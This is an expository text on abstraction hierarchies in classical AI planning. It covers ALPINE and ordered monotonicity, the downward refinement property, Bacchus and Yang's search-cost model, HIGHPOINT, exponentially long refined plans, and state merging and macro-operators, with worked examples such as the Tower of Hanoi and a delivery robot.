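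Even where the DRP holds, it does not guarantee that the completed plan will have a low cost. Yang and colleagues illustrate this by adding an operator to the three-disk puzzle that moves the medium and large disks together at a cost of 2, while every ordinary move costs 1. At the top level, moving the large disk alone has the lower cost, but completing that plan takes the usual seven moves. Moving the two disks together has a higher cost at that level but needs only one move of the small disk before it and one after, for a total cost of 4. A planner that commits to the lowest-cost abstract plan therefore ends up with a solution of cost 7. Left-Wedge retains the other abstract plan as an option, and it found the cost-4 solution after 13 nodes.

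## ALPINE: choosing levels so that added steps leave the abstract plan intact

The tests for the DRP start from an existing hierarchy. ALPINE, a program that Craig Knoblock developed in the early 1990s, builds one from the description of the domain and the problem. ABSTRIPS needed a person to rank the conditions first.

ALPINE arranges the levels so that steps added during refinement never change a fact that belongs to a higher level. It doesn't try to ensure that the planner can complete every abstract plan. Knoblock compares the arrangement of levels to the stages of designing a house. An architect can plan the layout first, then the framing, then the positions of the electrical outlets, but this order saves work only if placing an outlet never means moving a wall.

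### What ordered monotonicity guarantees

Knoblock and colleagues introduced ordered monotonicity in 1991. A refinement keeps all the steps of the abstract plan in the same order, and each step it adds must help supply a condition that the lower level restores. The refinement is *ordered* if none of the added steps adds or deletes a fact that the abstract level includes. A hierarchy has *ordered monotonicity* if every abstract plan that has no useless steps has only ordered refinements.

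Requiring ordered refinements is stricter than requiring monotonic ones. Suppose the abstract level leaves out whether a door is open but includes whether a corridor light is on, and opening the door also switches on the light. The abstract plan pushes a box into the next room. The refined plan opens the door and then pushes the box. If we drop the condition about the door, the step that opens it becomes unnecessary, and removing that step gives back the abstract plan. So the refinement is monotonic, but it isn't ordered, because the added step changes the light.

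Ordered monotonicity constrains every refinement of an abstract plan, so it holds trivially for a plan that has none. The DRP guarantees that a refinement exists. A hierarchy can have either property without the other.

An example from *Calculating Criticalities* shows that a hierarchy can have ordered monotonicity without the DRP. Suppose a planner must shape, drill and paint an object, and it can use a wooden block or a steel one, but only steel takes paint. Shaping a block destroys any holes and paint on it, and drilling destroys the paint. The hierarchy deals with shape first, then holes, then paint. Drilling doesn't affect the shape, and painting affects neither the shape nor the holes, so added steps never disturb a higher level. But the planner may begin by shaping the wooden block. It can then add the drilling but not the painting, so it has to return to the top level and choose the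 steel block. The hierarchy lacks the DRP because the plan for the wooden block can't be refined, even though a concrete plan exists. Knoblock credits this objection to David Smith and Mark Peot, who pointed out that the planner may commit to an object that makes refinement impossible.

The corridor light is an example of the reverse. If the robot can open every door and no step or goal depends on the light, the planner can complete every abstract plan, but doing so may change a fact at the abstract level.

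### From operators to levels

ABSTRIPS drops low-level conditions only from the preconditions, while ALPINE also drops them from the states, the effects and the goal, so they don't appear anywhere in the abstract problem.

In its basic form, ALPINE follows two rules. All the effects of an operator must be on the same level, and none of its preconditions may be on a higher level than its effects. A step added to supply a low-level condition therefore has all its effects on that condition's level and changes nothing higher up. Any unmet preconditions it has are no higher, so the steps added to supply them, and any further steps those need, also leave the higher levels unchanged.

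ALPINE represents the rules as a directed graph and derives the levels from it:

1. It creates a node for each condition. A condition and its negation share a node, since no operator can change one without changing the other.
2. For each operator, it draws arrows in both directions between the effects, and arrows from the effects to the preconditions. An arrow from X to Y means that X may not be on a lower level than Y.
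3. It merges conditions that lie on a cycle of arrows. Each of them must be at least as high as the others, so they all have to share a level.
4. It sorts the merged groups so that the remaining arrows all point downwards, and each group becomes a level.

The two-disk Tower of Hanoi has six conditions, one for each disk on each peg. Moving the big disk from peg 1 to peg 3 changes "big on 1" and "big on 3", so ALPINE draws arrows in both directions between them. The move also requires the small disk to be on neither peg, so ALPINE draws arrows from the big disk's conditions to "small on 1" and "small on 3". For moving the small disk from peg 1 to peg 2, ALPINE draws arrows in both directions between "small on 1" and "small on 2". It draws none to the big disk's conditions, because the small disk can move regardless of where the big one is.

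After ALPINE has processed all the moves, the three positions of the big disk form one group and the three positions of the small disk form another. The arrows between the groups all run from the big disk to the small one, so the big disk goes on the upper level. This is the hierarchy that has the DRP. ALPINE cannot produce the reverse hierarchy, in which the planner would have to change a higher-level fact by moving the small disk again so that the big disk could move.

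With three disks, the same procedure gives three levels. In the plans below, L, M and S stand for the large, medium and small disks.

| Level | Conditions added at this level | Plan at this level |
|---|---|---|
| top | position of the large disk | L 1→3 |
| middle | position of the medium disk | M 1→2, L 1→3, M 2→3 |
| bottom | position of the small disk | S 1→3, M 1→2, S 3→2, L 1→3, S 2→1, M 2→3, S 1→3 |

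The plan at each level contains the plan from the level above, and the added steps move only the disk introduced at that level. The basic procedure is fast because its running time is proportional to the total length of the operator descriptions.

However, the result depends on how the designer writes the operators. If a single operator moves any disk between any two pegs, the basic method distinguishes only one kind of condition, "disk on peg", and puts everything on the same level. Knoblock's extended version recovers the three levels by first determining which disks can block each other.

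### Why the levels depend on the problem

The two rules guarantee ordered monotonicity for every problem in a domain, but they often merge all the conditions into one level. ALPINE therefore considers only the operators that could help with the given problem. It starts from the goal, finds the operators that could achieve it, adds their preconditions as further goals, and repeats. An operator's side effects can then be on a lower level than the effect the planner uses it for. For a Tower of Hanoi problem that concerns only the two smaller disks, this gives two levels rather than three.

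Suppose a goal in the robot domain includes closing a door. The robot has to be in a room next to the door to close it, so the door's state cannot be on a lower level than the robot's room. But the robot may have to go through other doors to reach that room, and those doors must be open, so its room cannot be on a lower level than the state of the doors. The two kinds of condition form a cycle, so they share a level.

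If the goal concerns only boxes, the planner opens a door only to let the robot or a box through. By then, the plan has brought the robot to the room on the near side. ALPINE can therefore show that opening the door will never require sending the robot to another room, so it leaves out one of the arrows. This breaks the cycle and puts the doors on a lower level.

The same door may therefore be included in the level that a person approves for one plan and left below it for another. If the approved level includes the doors, no added step may open or close one, but if it leaves them out, the planner may open a door and leave it open without changing anything the person has seen. Someone who regularly approves plans for the same building would have to check each time which facts the abstract level includes.

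ALPINE can also expand the goal to get more levels. Suppose box A has to be in room 2 and next to box B. Boxes that are next to each other must be in the same room, so ALPINE adds the goal that B is in room 2. The planner can then get both boxes into the room at one level and push them together at a lower one. Without the extra goal, ALPINE would have to allow for the planner moving a box between rooms while pushing the two together, so it would put conditions about which room a box is in on the same level as conditions about which boxes are next to each other.

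If the arrows still permit several orders, ALPINE puts levels that contain goals as high as it can, so that it discovers impossible goals early. It also merges some levels of minor conditions, since each extra level takes time to process.

### Tests with robots and a machine shop

Knoblock tested the hierarchies in PRODIGY, which he had also used to test the ABSTRIPS levels. He used 250 randomly generated problems in an extended robot domain, 250 in a machine shop and 200 in the original STRIPS robot domain, and allowed 600 seconds for each problem. In each of the first two sets, 100 problems came from earlier experiments by Steven Minton. In the extended domain, the robot can carry objects as well as push them, and it may need to fetch keys to unlock doors. In the machine shop, the planner has to choose operations such as drilling and polishing, order them and assign them to machines.

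He describes one problem from each domain in detail:

| Problem | Without abstraction | With ALPINE's levels |
|---|---|---|
| extended robot domain: move three boxes in a building with locked doors | 194.6 seconds, 4,069 nodes, 76 steps | 19.2 seconds, 194 nodes, 45 steps |
| machine shop: make two parts | 164.7 seconds, 5,150 nodes | 7.0 seconds, 39 nodes, same number of steps |
| STRIPS robot domain: the five-goal problem with two doors to close | 14.5 seconds, 259 nodes, 25 steps | 10.2 seconds, 114 nodes, 19 steps |

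The times include the 0.3 to 4.5 seconds spent constructing the hierarchy, but not a preliminary analysis that ALPINE performs once for each domain. That analysis took 33.9 seconds for the extended robot domain.

In the problem with the locked doors, the top level contains only which room each box is in. The next level adds the robot's room, the keys, the locks and whether boxes are next to each other. Opening doors and walking up to things come last. Someone who approved the top-level plan would know that no refinement takes a box into a room the plan doesn't mention, but not which rooms the robot enters or which doors it leaves unlocked. The plan might also fail, because it may take a box through a locked door whose key the robot cannot reach.

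The benefit of ALPINE's levels depended on problem size. In the extended robot domain, PRODIGY solved each of the 206 solvable problems in under 200 seconds with the levels. Without them, it failed to solve some within 600 seconds and took more than three times as long in total. The difference in time over all the solvable problems was not statistically significant, because on small ones constructing and using the levels took more time than it saved. For plans of 40 steps or more, the levels made PRODIGY significantly faster. The same pattern held in the machine-shop domain, where the difference was significant for plans of ten steps or more.

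In the STRIPS robot domain, the levels made no significant difference to the time, but they shortened the plans. On the hardest problems, PRODIGY's plans were on average 50 percent longer without the levels. Knoblock's explanation is that most mistakes in this domain are easy to undo, so PRODIGY can leave them in the plan and add steps to correct them. PRODIGY's plans were also significantly shorter with ALPINE's levels than with the ABSTRIPS levels.

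Knoblock also compared ALPINE with hand-written search rules for PRODIGY. The two performed about equally well on the larger robot problems, and ALPINE did better on the larger machine-shop problems. Combining them worked even better on the larger solvable machine-shop problems, because the rules guide the search within a level.

These results support using ALPINE's levels on large problems, but they don't isolate the effect of ordered monotonicity. The ABSTRIPS levels lack this property and also differ from ALPINE's in other ways. For example, they are the same for every problem in the domain.

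### When all the conditions end up on one level

ALPINE's rules exclude any arrangement of levels in which an added step might disturb a higher level, even if no such step could ever occur in a plan. As a result, ALPINE sometimes finds no levels at all, as in the blocks world, a standard test domain in which a planner stacks blocks on a table. To put A on B and B on C, the planner could place C first, then B, then A, without disturbing a lower block already in place. ALPINE misses this hierarchy because it considers only the operators, under which moving any block might interfere with any other.

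In *Forbidding Preconditions and Ordered Abstraction Hierarchies*, Fink and Yang (1993) traced part of the problem to the rule about preconditions. In their example, a robot needs two keys to unlock a safe. Once the safe is open, the robot can put the keys inside. If the robot drops a key, it can pick that key up again only by losing the other.

ALPINE finds a cycle here. The robot can pick up the keys only if they are not in the safe, and it can put them in the safe only if the safe is open. To open the safe, the robot must first unlock it, which requires the keys. ALPINE therefore places all the conditions on one level.

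But a robot that has dropped a key can never hold both again. No plan can include steps that recover the keys in order to unlock the safe, so the hierarchy doesn't need to guard against what such steps might disturb. Fink and Yang call holding each key a *forbidding precondition* of unlocking the safe, because once it is false, no later plan can use that operator. Holding each key is also a forbidding precondition of putting the keys in the safe. Without the arrows to these preconditions, the cycle disappears and the domain has four levels. From top to bottom, they concern whether the robot holds the keys, whether the keys are in the safe, whether the safe is open and whether it is unlocked.

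Fink and Yang state a theorem, which Fink proved in *Justified Plans and Ordered Hierarchies*, that a hierarchy has ordered monotonicity for every problem in a domain if and only if each operator has all its effects on one level and no preconditions on a higher level, except forbidding ones. ALPINE's rules were therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary, and relaxing the new requirements any further would lose the property.

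To use the theorem, a program has to identify which preconditions are forbidding, which means establishing that no plan of any length exists. Fink and Yang's quick test starts by marking all the preconditions of an operator. It removes the mark from a precondition if some operator can achieve it without undoing any other marked one, and repeats this until nothing changes. Any precondition that keeps its mark is certainly forbidding. A search for short plans can show that some of the others are not forbidding.

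If neither method settles the question, a learning procedure leaves out the doubtful arrows and adds them later if they prove necessary during planning. This may produce more levels, but until the procedure has found all the necessary arrows, the hierarchy may lack ordered monotonicity, and the planner could disturb an abstract plan that someone has already approved.

Fink's thesis also defines weaker "semi-ordered" hierarchies, which allow still more levels. Knoblock agreed that the underlying definitions exclude some pathological cases, such as plans that achieve a condition, undo it and achieve it again, but he was unsure whether they would produce better hierarchies than ALPINE's.

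### Ordering conditions by estimated difficulty

In the wooden block example, added steps never disturb anything, so more levels do not help. The planner goes wrong because it leaves the hardest condition until last. Bundy and colleagues address this by basing criticalities on estimates of how difficult each condition is to achieve.

Their main method treats conditions like electrical resistors. An operator needs all its preconditions, so their difficulties add up, like resistors in series. If several operators achieve the same condition, they act like resistors in parallel, and each additional one lowers the difficulty. Every condition starts with a difficulty of 1, and the program repeats two calculations until the numbers settle:

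difficulty of an operator = sum of the difficulties of its preconditions

1 / difficulty of a condition = 1 + sum of 1 / difficulty of each operator that achieves it

In the workshop, shaping has one precondition, that there is an object to shape. No operator can change this, so its difficulty stays at 1, and the difficulty of "shaped" is 1 / (1 + 1/1) = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for "drilled". Painting also requires the object to be steel, so the painting operator has a difficulty of 2, and the difficulty of "painted" is 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 0.67. "Painted" therefore goes on a higher level than the other two, and the planner picks a steel block at the start.

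However, this hierarchy lacks ordered monotonicity. Shaping and drilling both destroy paint, so adding these steps at the lower level can undo the abstract plan's painting. To keep the paint, the planner has to put the shaping and drilling steps before the painting. ALPINE's order protects the abstract plan, but it may begin with a block that cannot be painted.

Bundy and his co-authors compared the two methods on four benchmark domains, using the planner AbTweak:

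| Domain | How the resistor method's levels differ from ALPINE's | Result with the resistor method |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi with three disks | no difference | 57 nodes, as with ALPINE; 379 without abstraction |
| robot moving boxes, two doors locked | opening doors comes above attaching or loading boxes | 8 of 120 problems unsolved; 9 with ALPINE |
| printing files | plugging in devices comes above switching them on and loading files | much less backtracking than with ALPINE |
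| shaping, drilling and painting | painting comes above shaping and drilling | less backtracking than with ALPINE |

In the printing domain, only one computer and one printer were close enough to a power outlet. ALPINE left plugging in until last, so AbTweak could plan to use a machine with no outlet within reach. In the robot domain with locked doors, the difference in performance came entirely from a few problems where ALPINE's levels led to extensive backtracking. When the robot could open every door, the two methods performed almost equally well.

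The comparison also included HIGHPOINT, Bacchus and Yang's program for improving ALPINE's hierarchies. It came close to the resistor method on the robot and printing problems but did worse on the workshop problems, where it merged shaping, drilling and painting into one level. ALPINE constructed its levels in about 0.01 seconds, the resistor method in less than a second and HIGHPOINT in between 8 and 22 seconds.

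Bundy and his co-authors had not found a domain in which their method did worse than the other two, but four domains are a small sample, and in two of them the problems depended on a scarce resource that ALPINE considered late. Their method also uses only the operators and ignores the goal and the starting state, so it would put painting first even if every block in the workshop were steel. ALPINE's order would then never lead to a block that cannot take paint, and it would still protect the abstract plan.

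## Hierarchies that make planning slower

Suppose a planner must shape and paint a block, and only steel blocks can be painted. If it chooses a wooden block, it wastes all the work it does before it reaches the painting step. How much such mistakes slow the whole search depends on how often the planner makes them and how late it discovers them. *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1992) combines both factors in a model based on the probability that an abstract plan can be refined. In experiments with ABSTRIPS and AbTweak, abstraction made search more efficient only where most abstract plans could be refined, and elsewhere it sometimes made search less efficient. Earlier analyses predicted large reductions in search because they assumed that the planner would never have to give up an abstract plan.

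### The cost of a dead end

The model treats the search as a tree of plans. The root is a placeholder with a single step, "solve the problem". Below each plan are its possible refinements at the next level, and the concrete plans are at the bottom. The model uses these quantities:

- n is the number of levels below the root. The root is at level n and the concrete plans are at level 0.
- B is the number of possible refinements of each plan.
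- k is the number of steps needed to fill a gap, so each refinement is k times as long as the plan above it.
- b is the number of choices at each step, so filling one gap takes about b^k units of work.
- p is the probability that a plan can be refined to the next level.

A plan at level i has k^(n−i) gaps, so refining it takes k^(n−i)·b^k work. With n = 4 and k = 3, if every plan can be refined, the planner fills 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 gaps to reach a concrete plan of 81 steps. The total work is 40·b^k.

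If p is less than 1, some plans are dead ends, which no chain of refinements connects to a concrete plan. To find this out, the planner has to try to refine the plan and, if it succeeds, exhaust all B results. Bacchus and Yang give the expected work as a recurrence:

work(i) = k^(n−i)·b^k + pB·work(i−1), with work(0) = 0

With B = 10 and p = 0.5, pB is 5, and the cost of a dead end grows quickly with its level:

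- work(1) = 27·b^k
- work(2) = (9 + 5 × 27)·b^k = 144·b^k
- work(3) = (3 + 5 × 144)·b^k = 723·b^k

The planner makes its first real choice at level 3, one level below the top. One wrong choice there adds about 18 times as much work as the entire search takes when p = 1. The abandoned plan has only three steps, and refining it once takes 3·b^k. The rest of the work comes from refining its descendants.

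### Why intermediate probabilities are the worst

The total search effort also depends on how many dead ends the planner tries. If m of its B candidate plans lead to a solution, a planner that picks at random tries (B − m)/(m + 1) dead ends on average before it finds a plan that works. The following results average over the possible values of m for n = 4, k = 3 and B = 10, and give search effort in multiples of b^k.

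| p | Dead ends tried at each level | Cost of a dead end at level 3 | Cost of the whole search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 4 | 14 | 311 |
| 0.5 | about 1 | 723 | 927 |
| 0.9 | about 0.1 | 2,271 | 323 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 40 |

When p is very low, the planner tries many dead ends but rejects most of them almost immediately. When p is high, it rarely chooses a dead end, but it can refine one a long way before every branch fails, which takes a lot of search. At intermediate values of p, dead ends are common and take a lot of search to reject.

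The boundary between the low and intermediate regions is at p = 1/B, where a plan has on average one refinement that can itself be refined. Below it, the number of plans left to examine shrinks from level to level, and above it the number grows. For large n, the recurrence gives three regions:

- If p = 1, the cost grows in proportion to k^(n−1)·b^k.
- If p is below 1/B, it grows at the same rate, though with a larger constant factor.
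- If p is between 1/B and 1, it grows in proportion to (pB)^(n−2)·k^(n−1)·b^k. At exactly 1/B, the extra factor is n.

Bacchus and Yang found the low region of little practical use because B is usually large. If a plan has 200 possible refinements, the region ends at p = 0.005. Even a hierarchy in which only one plan in ten can be refined is well inside the intermediate region, with pB = 20. The other extreme, p = 1, requires the DRP, which most hierarchies lack.

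It is also harder to keep p high when plans are long, because the planner must fill every gap in a plan to refine it. Suppose each gap can be filled with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A plan with three gaps can then be refined with probability 0.73, one with nine gaps with probability 0.39, and one with 27 gaps with probability 0.06. So p tends to fall towards the lower levels, where plans are longer, although in the model hierarchies generally do better when p rises towards those levels. Suppose the two refinements from level 3 to level 1 in the example have p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. The work spent on a dead end at level 3 is then 453·b^k if the refinement with p = 0.2 comes first and 507·b^k if it comes second, because an early failure wastes less work.

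If a person has to approve each level 3 plan before the planner refines it, the number of dead ends also determines how many plans that person must review. The average is about two at p = 0.5 and between five and six at p = 0.05, even though the computer spends less time searching at p = 0.05.

### Dead ends that share a fault

If plans fail independently, as the model assumes, the recurrence overstates the work spent on dead ends, because it gives a dead end the same probability p of surviving its first refinement as any other plan. When p = 0.5 and a plan has ten refinements, the chance that none of them can be refined further is only about one in a thousand, so under independence almost every dead end would fail immediately. Correcting the recurrence for this reduces the total search work at p = 0.5 from 927·b^k to about 79·b^k. That is still twice the work at p = 1, but the steep growth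 is gone.

The higher figure is realistic when every refinement of a plan shares the plan's fault. The wooden block is an example, because it cannot be painted however the planner drills it. A route through a door that will not open has the same effect if the planner works out how to hold the boxes before checking the door. Planning time with a hierarchy therefore depends on both the proportion of bad plans and how much work the planner does between making a bad choice and reaching the condition that exposes it.

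A problem with no solution is the extreme case, since every plan in the tree is a dead end. By the original recurrence, the work needed to establish that no solution exists is 8·b^k at p = 0.05 and 3,616·b^k at p = 0.5. It approaches 27,931·b^k as p approaches 1, because the planner can refine almost every plan until the last level. A hierarchy that comes close to the DRP can therefore be excellent for solvable problems but make the planner very slow to recognise an unsolvable one.

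### HIGHPOINT

Bacchus and Yang used the model to design HIGHPOINT, which modifies ALPINE's hierarchies when they seem likely to cause backtracking. It keeps to the orders of conditions that ALPINE's rules permit, so its hierarchies also have ordered monotonicity. It then tests these orders in three stages:

1. For two groups of conditions that could go on successive levels, it picks random pairs of operators that might be neighbours in an abstract plan. It asks AbTweak to fill the gap between each pair within a time limit. The proportion of gaps filled is its estimate of p.
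2. If the estimate is below a threshold chosen by the user, whichever group goes first, it merges the two groups into one level.
3. It orders the remaining groups so that the estimates tend to rise from the top level to the bottom.

In one test domain, a robot pulls or carries boxes between rooms. ALPINE puts the boxes' rooms at the top. Its rules don't determine the order of three other conditions: whether a box is attached to the robot, whether it is loaded onto the robot, and whether a door is open. ALPINE happens to put the doors last. If some doors cannot be opened, HIGHPOINT fails to fill some gaps that involve doors, so it puts the doors directly below the rooms. The planner then finds a blocked route before it works out how to hold the boxes.

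Bacchus and Yang compared the two kinds of hierarchy in AbTweak:

| Domain | HIGHPOINT's change | Speed compared with ALPINE's hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| moving boxes when some doors cannot be opened | moves the doors up | almost 2 times as fast |
| printing files when few devices are near an outlet | merges "plugged in" with "switched on" | more than 3 times as fast |
| flying cargo when few airports allow a change of terminal | merges the airport and terminal levels | about 4 times as fast |

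In the cargo domain, merging these levels left no useful abstraction, so the planner did best without a hierarchy. With ALPINE's levels, the planner could choose a route through several airports and then find that the cargo could not change terminals at one of them. On longer routes it ran out of time, while the version without abstraction still found solutions.

The model predicts that more levels are better for sufficiently long plans, but merging levels can be consistent with it because the factor (pB)^(n−2) also grows with each level. Bacchus and Yang concluded from their tests that this factor still dominated at the problem sizes they could solve.

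A later paper, *Computing Abstraction Hierarchies by Numerical Simulation* by Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues, found a smaller advantage for HIGHPOINT in the box-moving domain with two doors locked. For eight-step plans, AbTweak took an average of 29.0 seconds with HIGHPOINT's levels and 39.4 seconds with ALPINE's, though the numbers of nodes were almost the same, 753 and 775. The advantage may have been larger in the earlier comparison because Bacchus and Yang had put two doors between every pair of adjacent rooms, which gave the planner many more routes to try.

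HIGHPOINT also takes much longer than ALPINE to build its levels. The extra time is worthwhile only if the user has many problems to solve in the same domain, or a few hard ones.

Its estimates are rough because it measures how often a single gap can be filled, whereas p in the model applies to a whole plan. An estimate of 0.9 may pass the threshold even though most plans with nine gaps will fail. Bacchus and Yang suggested improving it by using their formulas to predict the total work for each candidate hierarchy, and by building a separate hierarchy for each problem, as ALPINE can.

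### When search grows only linearly

Knoblock's claim that abstraction can reduce search from exponential to linear in plan length depends on four conditions. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* acknowledges that such conditions would be hard to guarantee in general.

1. Every gap takes about the same small number of steps to fill.
2. The planner can fill each gap without regard to the others.
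3. The planner never has to backtrack across levels.
4. Longer plans have more levels.

The Tower of Hanoi meets all four conditions if each disk has its own abstraction level. Knoblock (1993) confirmed the linear growth for this puzzle experimentally in *Empirical Results*.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook. If the number of levels is fixed, the gaps get longer as the plan does. With three levels below the root, a plan of 1,000 steps has k = 10 and one of 8,000 steps has k = 20, so the work for each gap rises from b^10 to b^20. Search still grows exponentially, although far more slowly than without abstraction. In the blocks world, for example, it is hard to add levels as problems grow.

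If only the third condition fails, the hierarchy can still greatly reduce search, at least for long plans. With k = 3 and pB = 5, the amount of search in the intermediate region grows roughly as the plan's length to the power 2.5, which is much worse than linear but far better than exponential. In the 81-step example, even the pessimistic figure of 927·b^3 is tiny compared with the b^81 that a blind search would need.

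The first two conditions matter more. The planner may have to solve interacting gaps together, as with the pieces of the twelve-step plan. If all 27 gaps at the lowest level of the example interacted, the size of the search would be b^81, as in a blind search. A single gap that needs 81 steps would have the same effect. Bacchus and Yang therefore think the most important feature of a hierarchy is its ability to divide a problem into smaller, independent parts. ALPINE's ordered monotonicity helps because the planner does not need extra steps to repair higher-level facts, but it does not ensure that the gaps are short or independent.

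### Quick to refine, but exponentially too long

All these results measure the time needed to find a plan against the length of the plan found, which may be much longer than necessary. Bäckström and Jonsson showed in 1995 that Knoblock's method for creating hierarchies automatically can lead to plans exponentially longer than the shortest one.

For example, this can happen when a robot has to open a safe using either a lever or a button. The lever works only when every disk of a Tower of Hanoi is on peg 3, and the disks all start on peg 1. The button is under a cover that the robot can remove in one step, so the shortest plan is to remove the cover and press the button.

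Suppose the top level contains only whether the safe is open. The disks come next, from the largest to the smallest, each on its own level, and the cover comes last. This hierarchy has both of the properties that researchers had sought:

- It has ordered monotonicity, because it follows ALPINE's rules. Moving a disk or removing the cover never changes a higher-level fact.
- It has the DRP. At each level, the planner needs at most one new step to fill a gap, so the hierarchy passes Bacchus and Yang's test even when connecting plans may have only one step.

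The top level has two abstract plans, "pull the lever" and "press the button". Both have one step, so the planner has no reason to prefer either. If it chooses the lever and there are three disks, it adds the same moves before the pull as in ALPINE's three-level hierarchy for the puzzle. The plan grows from one step to two, then four, then eight.

The cover is irrelevant to this plan, so the last level adds nothing. With d disks the plan has 2^d steps (1,024 for ten disks and 1,048,576 for twenty), while using the button always takes two.

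Once the planner has chosen the lever, all four conditions for linear search hold: the plan doubles in length at each disk level, the gaps are independent, the planner never backtracks, and every disk adds a level. The planner's work is proportional to the length of its plan, but that length grows exponentially with the number of disks. A planner without abstraction that tried the shortest action sequences first would find the button after at most 14 sequences, because only three actions are possible at the start and three or four after each of them.

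The DRP makes this mistake harder to correct. Because every abstract plan can be completed, the planner never has to return to the top level and consider the button. If the lever had been broken in a way that appeared only at a lower level, the planner would have had to go back and would have found the button.

In their later work on refinement and heuristics, Bäckström and Jonsson use a three-state example to prove that guaranteeing a plan can be completed does not guarantee that it is the shortest. The concrete problem has steps from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and directly from 1 to 3. The abstract version omits the direct step. Every abstract path can be followed in the concrete problem without backtracking, even under the strictest of their three definitions of refinement, but the abstract path from 1 to 3 takes two steps where one would do. They explain that this can happen because the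 definitions include no measure of length or cost.

Whether a hierarchy leads to good plans thus depends on how well the abstract level predicts the cost of completing each plan. If the lever's abstract cost rose with the number of disks, a planner that compared costs would choose the button.

Someone who approves "pull the lever" knows that the plan can be completed and that none of the added steps will affect the safe. Neither guarantee limits the number of steps. The person could set a limit of, say, 100 steps, but with ten disks no refinement of the lever plan would meet it. The planner would have to return to the top level and ask for approval of the button, so the hierarchy would no longer let it avoid backtracking.

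## A delivery problem abstracted in three ways

Most of the planners described so far simplify a problem by leaving out conditions. A planner can also treat several states as one, or combine several steps into one. A small delivery problem shows how these methods differ in whether they produce abstract plans that a robot cannot carry out.

Three rooms, A, B and C, lie in a row. A robot can walk freely between A and B, but a door separates B from C. The robot can open the door only from C's side and can never close it. There is also a package, which the robot can pick up if they are in the same room, carry and put down. The robot is in one of three rooms, the package is in one of the rooms or in the robot's grip, and the door is open or shut, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 states.

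At the start, the robot is in A, the package is in B and the door is shut. The goal is to have the package in C. If the door were open, four steps would be enough: go to B, pick up the package, go to C, put it down. With the door shut, there is no concrete plan, because the robot can open the door only from C. The robot can reach only 6 of the 24 states, those in which the door is shut, the robot is in A or B, and the package is in A, in B or in its grip.

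### Leaving out the door

If the abstract level ignores the door, 12 states remain. Going from B to C requires only that the robot be in B, so the four-step plan reaches the goal at the abstract level. The planner cannot refine that plan, and returning to the abstract level doesn't help, because every other plan also takes the robot through the door. The downward refinement property would not prevent this failure, since it covers only problems that have a solution.

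The abstract state in which the robot and the package are both in C is *spurious*. *The computational complexity of avoiding spurious states in state space abstraction* (Zilles and Holte, 2010) defines a spurious state as one that is reachable in the abstraction although no matching concrete state is reachable. Here all 12 abstract states are reachable in the abstraction, but only 6 match a reachable concrete state. The other 6 are spurious. Four have the robot in C, and two have the package in C while the robot is in A or B.

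Which states are spurious depends on where the robot starts. If the door is open, or if the robot starts in C and can open it, none of the 12 is spurious. The goal is impossible from 6 of the 24 possible starting states, but the planner finds an abstract plan for those as well. A reader cannot tell whether a plan was made for one of those 6, because the plan doesn't mention the door.

### Merging two rooms

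Suppose the abstract level instead keeps the door but treats A and B as a single region. The robot is in the region or in C, the package is in the region, in C or in the robot's grip, and the door is open or shut. This also gives 12 states.

With the door shut, the robot can pick up the package and put it down, but it cannot get to C even at the abstract level, so the planner correctly finds no plan. With the door open, the abstract plan is to pick up the package, go to C and put the package down. The planner refines this plan by adding a walk from A to B at the beginning.

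The planner can complete every abstract plan of this kind from any of the 24 starting states. A step may require the robot to be in a particular room of the region, next to the package or the door, but the robot can always walk there without changing anything the abstract level includes.

Merging B and C instead would allow an abstract plan that fails in the concrete problem. In that plan, the robot walks from A into the merged region and then opens the door, because the door opens from C. In the concrete problem, the robot would be in B, on the wrong side of the door.

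In *Speeding Up Problem Solving by Abstraction*, Holte, Mkadmi and colleagues developed a general method of merging states. They treat a problem as a graph, with a node for each state and an edge for each possible step, and group the nodes to form the abstract level. If the planner can get from any state in a group to any other without leaving the group, it can refine every abstract plan without backtracking across levels.

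The STAR algorithm picks one state as a hub and groups it with all the ungrouped states reachable from it in a few steps. It repeats this until every state belongs to a group, then groups the groups in the same way until only one is left. If every step is reversible, each group is connected in the required sense. Opening the door in the delivery problem is not reversible, so a group that included states from both before and after the door is opened could be unsafe.

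Merging A and B does not fully meet the condition either. The robot can move the package from A to B only by picking it up, which is a change at the abstract level. This is harmless when the goal is to have the package in C. If the goal were to have it in A, a package in B would already count as delivered at the abstract level, and the planner would have to add a step visible at that level to move it to A.

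Holte and colleagues also worked out when merging saves time. Suppose each group contains c states and the planner never has to pass through more than d states to cross a group. With n states in total, there are log n / log c levels, and the plan becomes at most d times longer at each one. If ω is the most work needed to refine a single step, then:

total work ≤ ω · n^(log d / log c)

With c = 16 and d = 4, the exponent is 0.5, so for a million states the total is at most 1,000ω. Blind search typically needs work at least proportional to n. Good groups are therefore large but quick to cross.

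In their tests, merging greatly reduced search but made plans longer. On problems with six blocks to stack, a standard refinement method averaged 682 units of work, compared with 7,973 for breadth-first search, but its plans had an average length of 22.3 rather than the optimal 13.2. A variant that could also use groups outside the abstract plan reduced the length to 16.2 with about the same amount of work. This variant is less suitable if someone has approved the abstract plan, because it may depart from that plan to find a shorter route. When merging left only a few large groups, most of the reduction in search disappeared.

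STAR also needs a list of every state. The six-block problem has only 7,057, but many planning problems have far too many to list.

### Bundling steps into a macro-operator

A *macro-operator*, or macro, is a fixed sequence of operators that the planner can use as a single step. In the delivery problem, the four steps from A to C could form a macro called "fetch and deliver". Its preconditions are that the robot is in A, the package is in B and the door is open. The robot must also hold the package before putting it down, but this is not a precondition of the macro because an earlier step ensures it.

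The planner cannot apply the macro when the door is shut, so it does not mistakenly conclude that delivery is possible. When the door is open, it reaches the goal in one step instead of four. However, all 24 states remain, and the macro gives the planner one more option to consider.

Holte and colleagues put macros and dropped preconditions in the same category, *embeddings*, because both keep the original problem and add connections to it. A macro adds a shortcut between states that a sequence of steps already connects. Dropping a precondition can connect states that no sequence of steps connects, which is how false plans arise.

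*Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) traces the idea of macros to a 1968 paper by Saul Amarel and their first implementation to STRIPS, which saved them to speed up later planning. Korf used macros for problems in which the planner has to temporarily undo goals it has already achieved. On Rubik's Cube, for instance, placing another small cube usually means moving some that are already in place. Each of Korf's macros may move those cubes, but it puts them back by the end and places one more.

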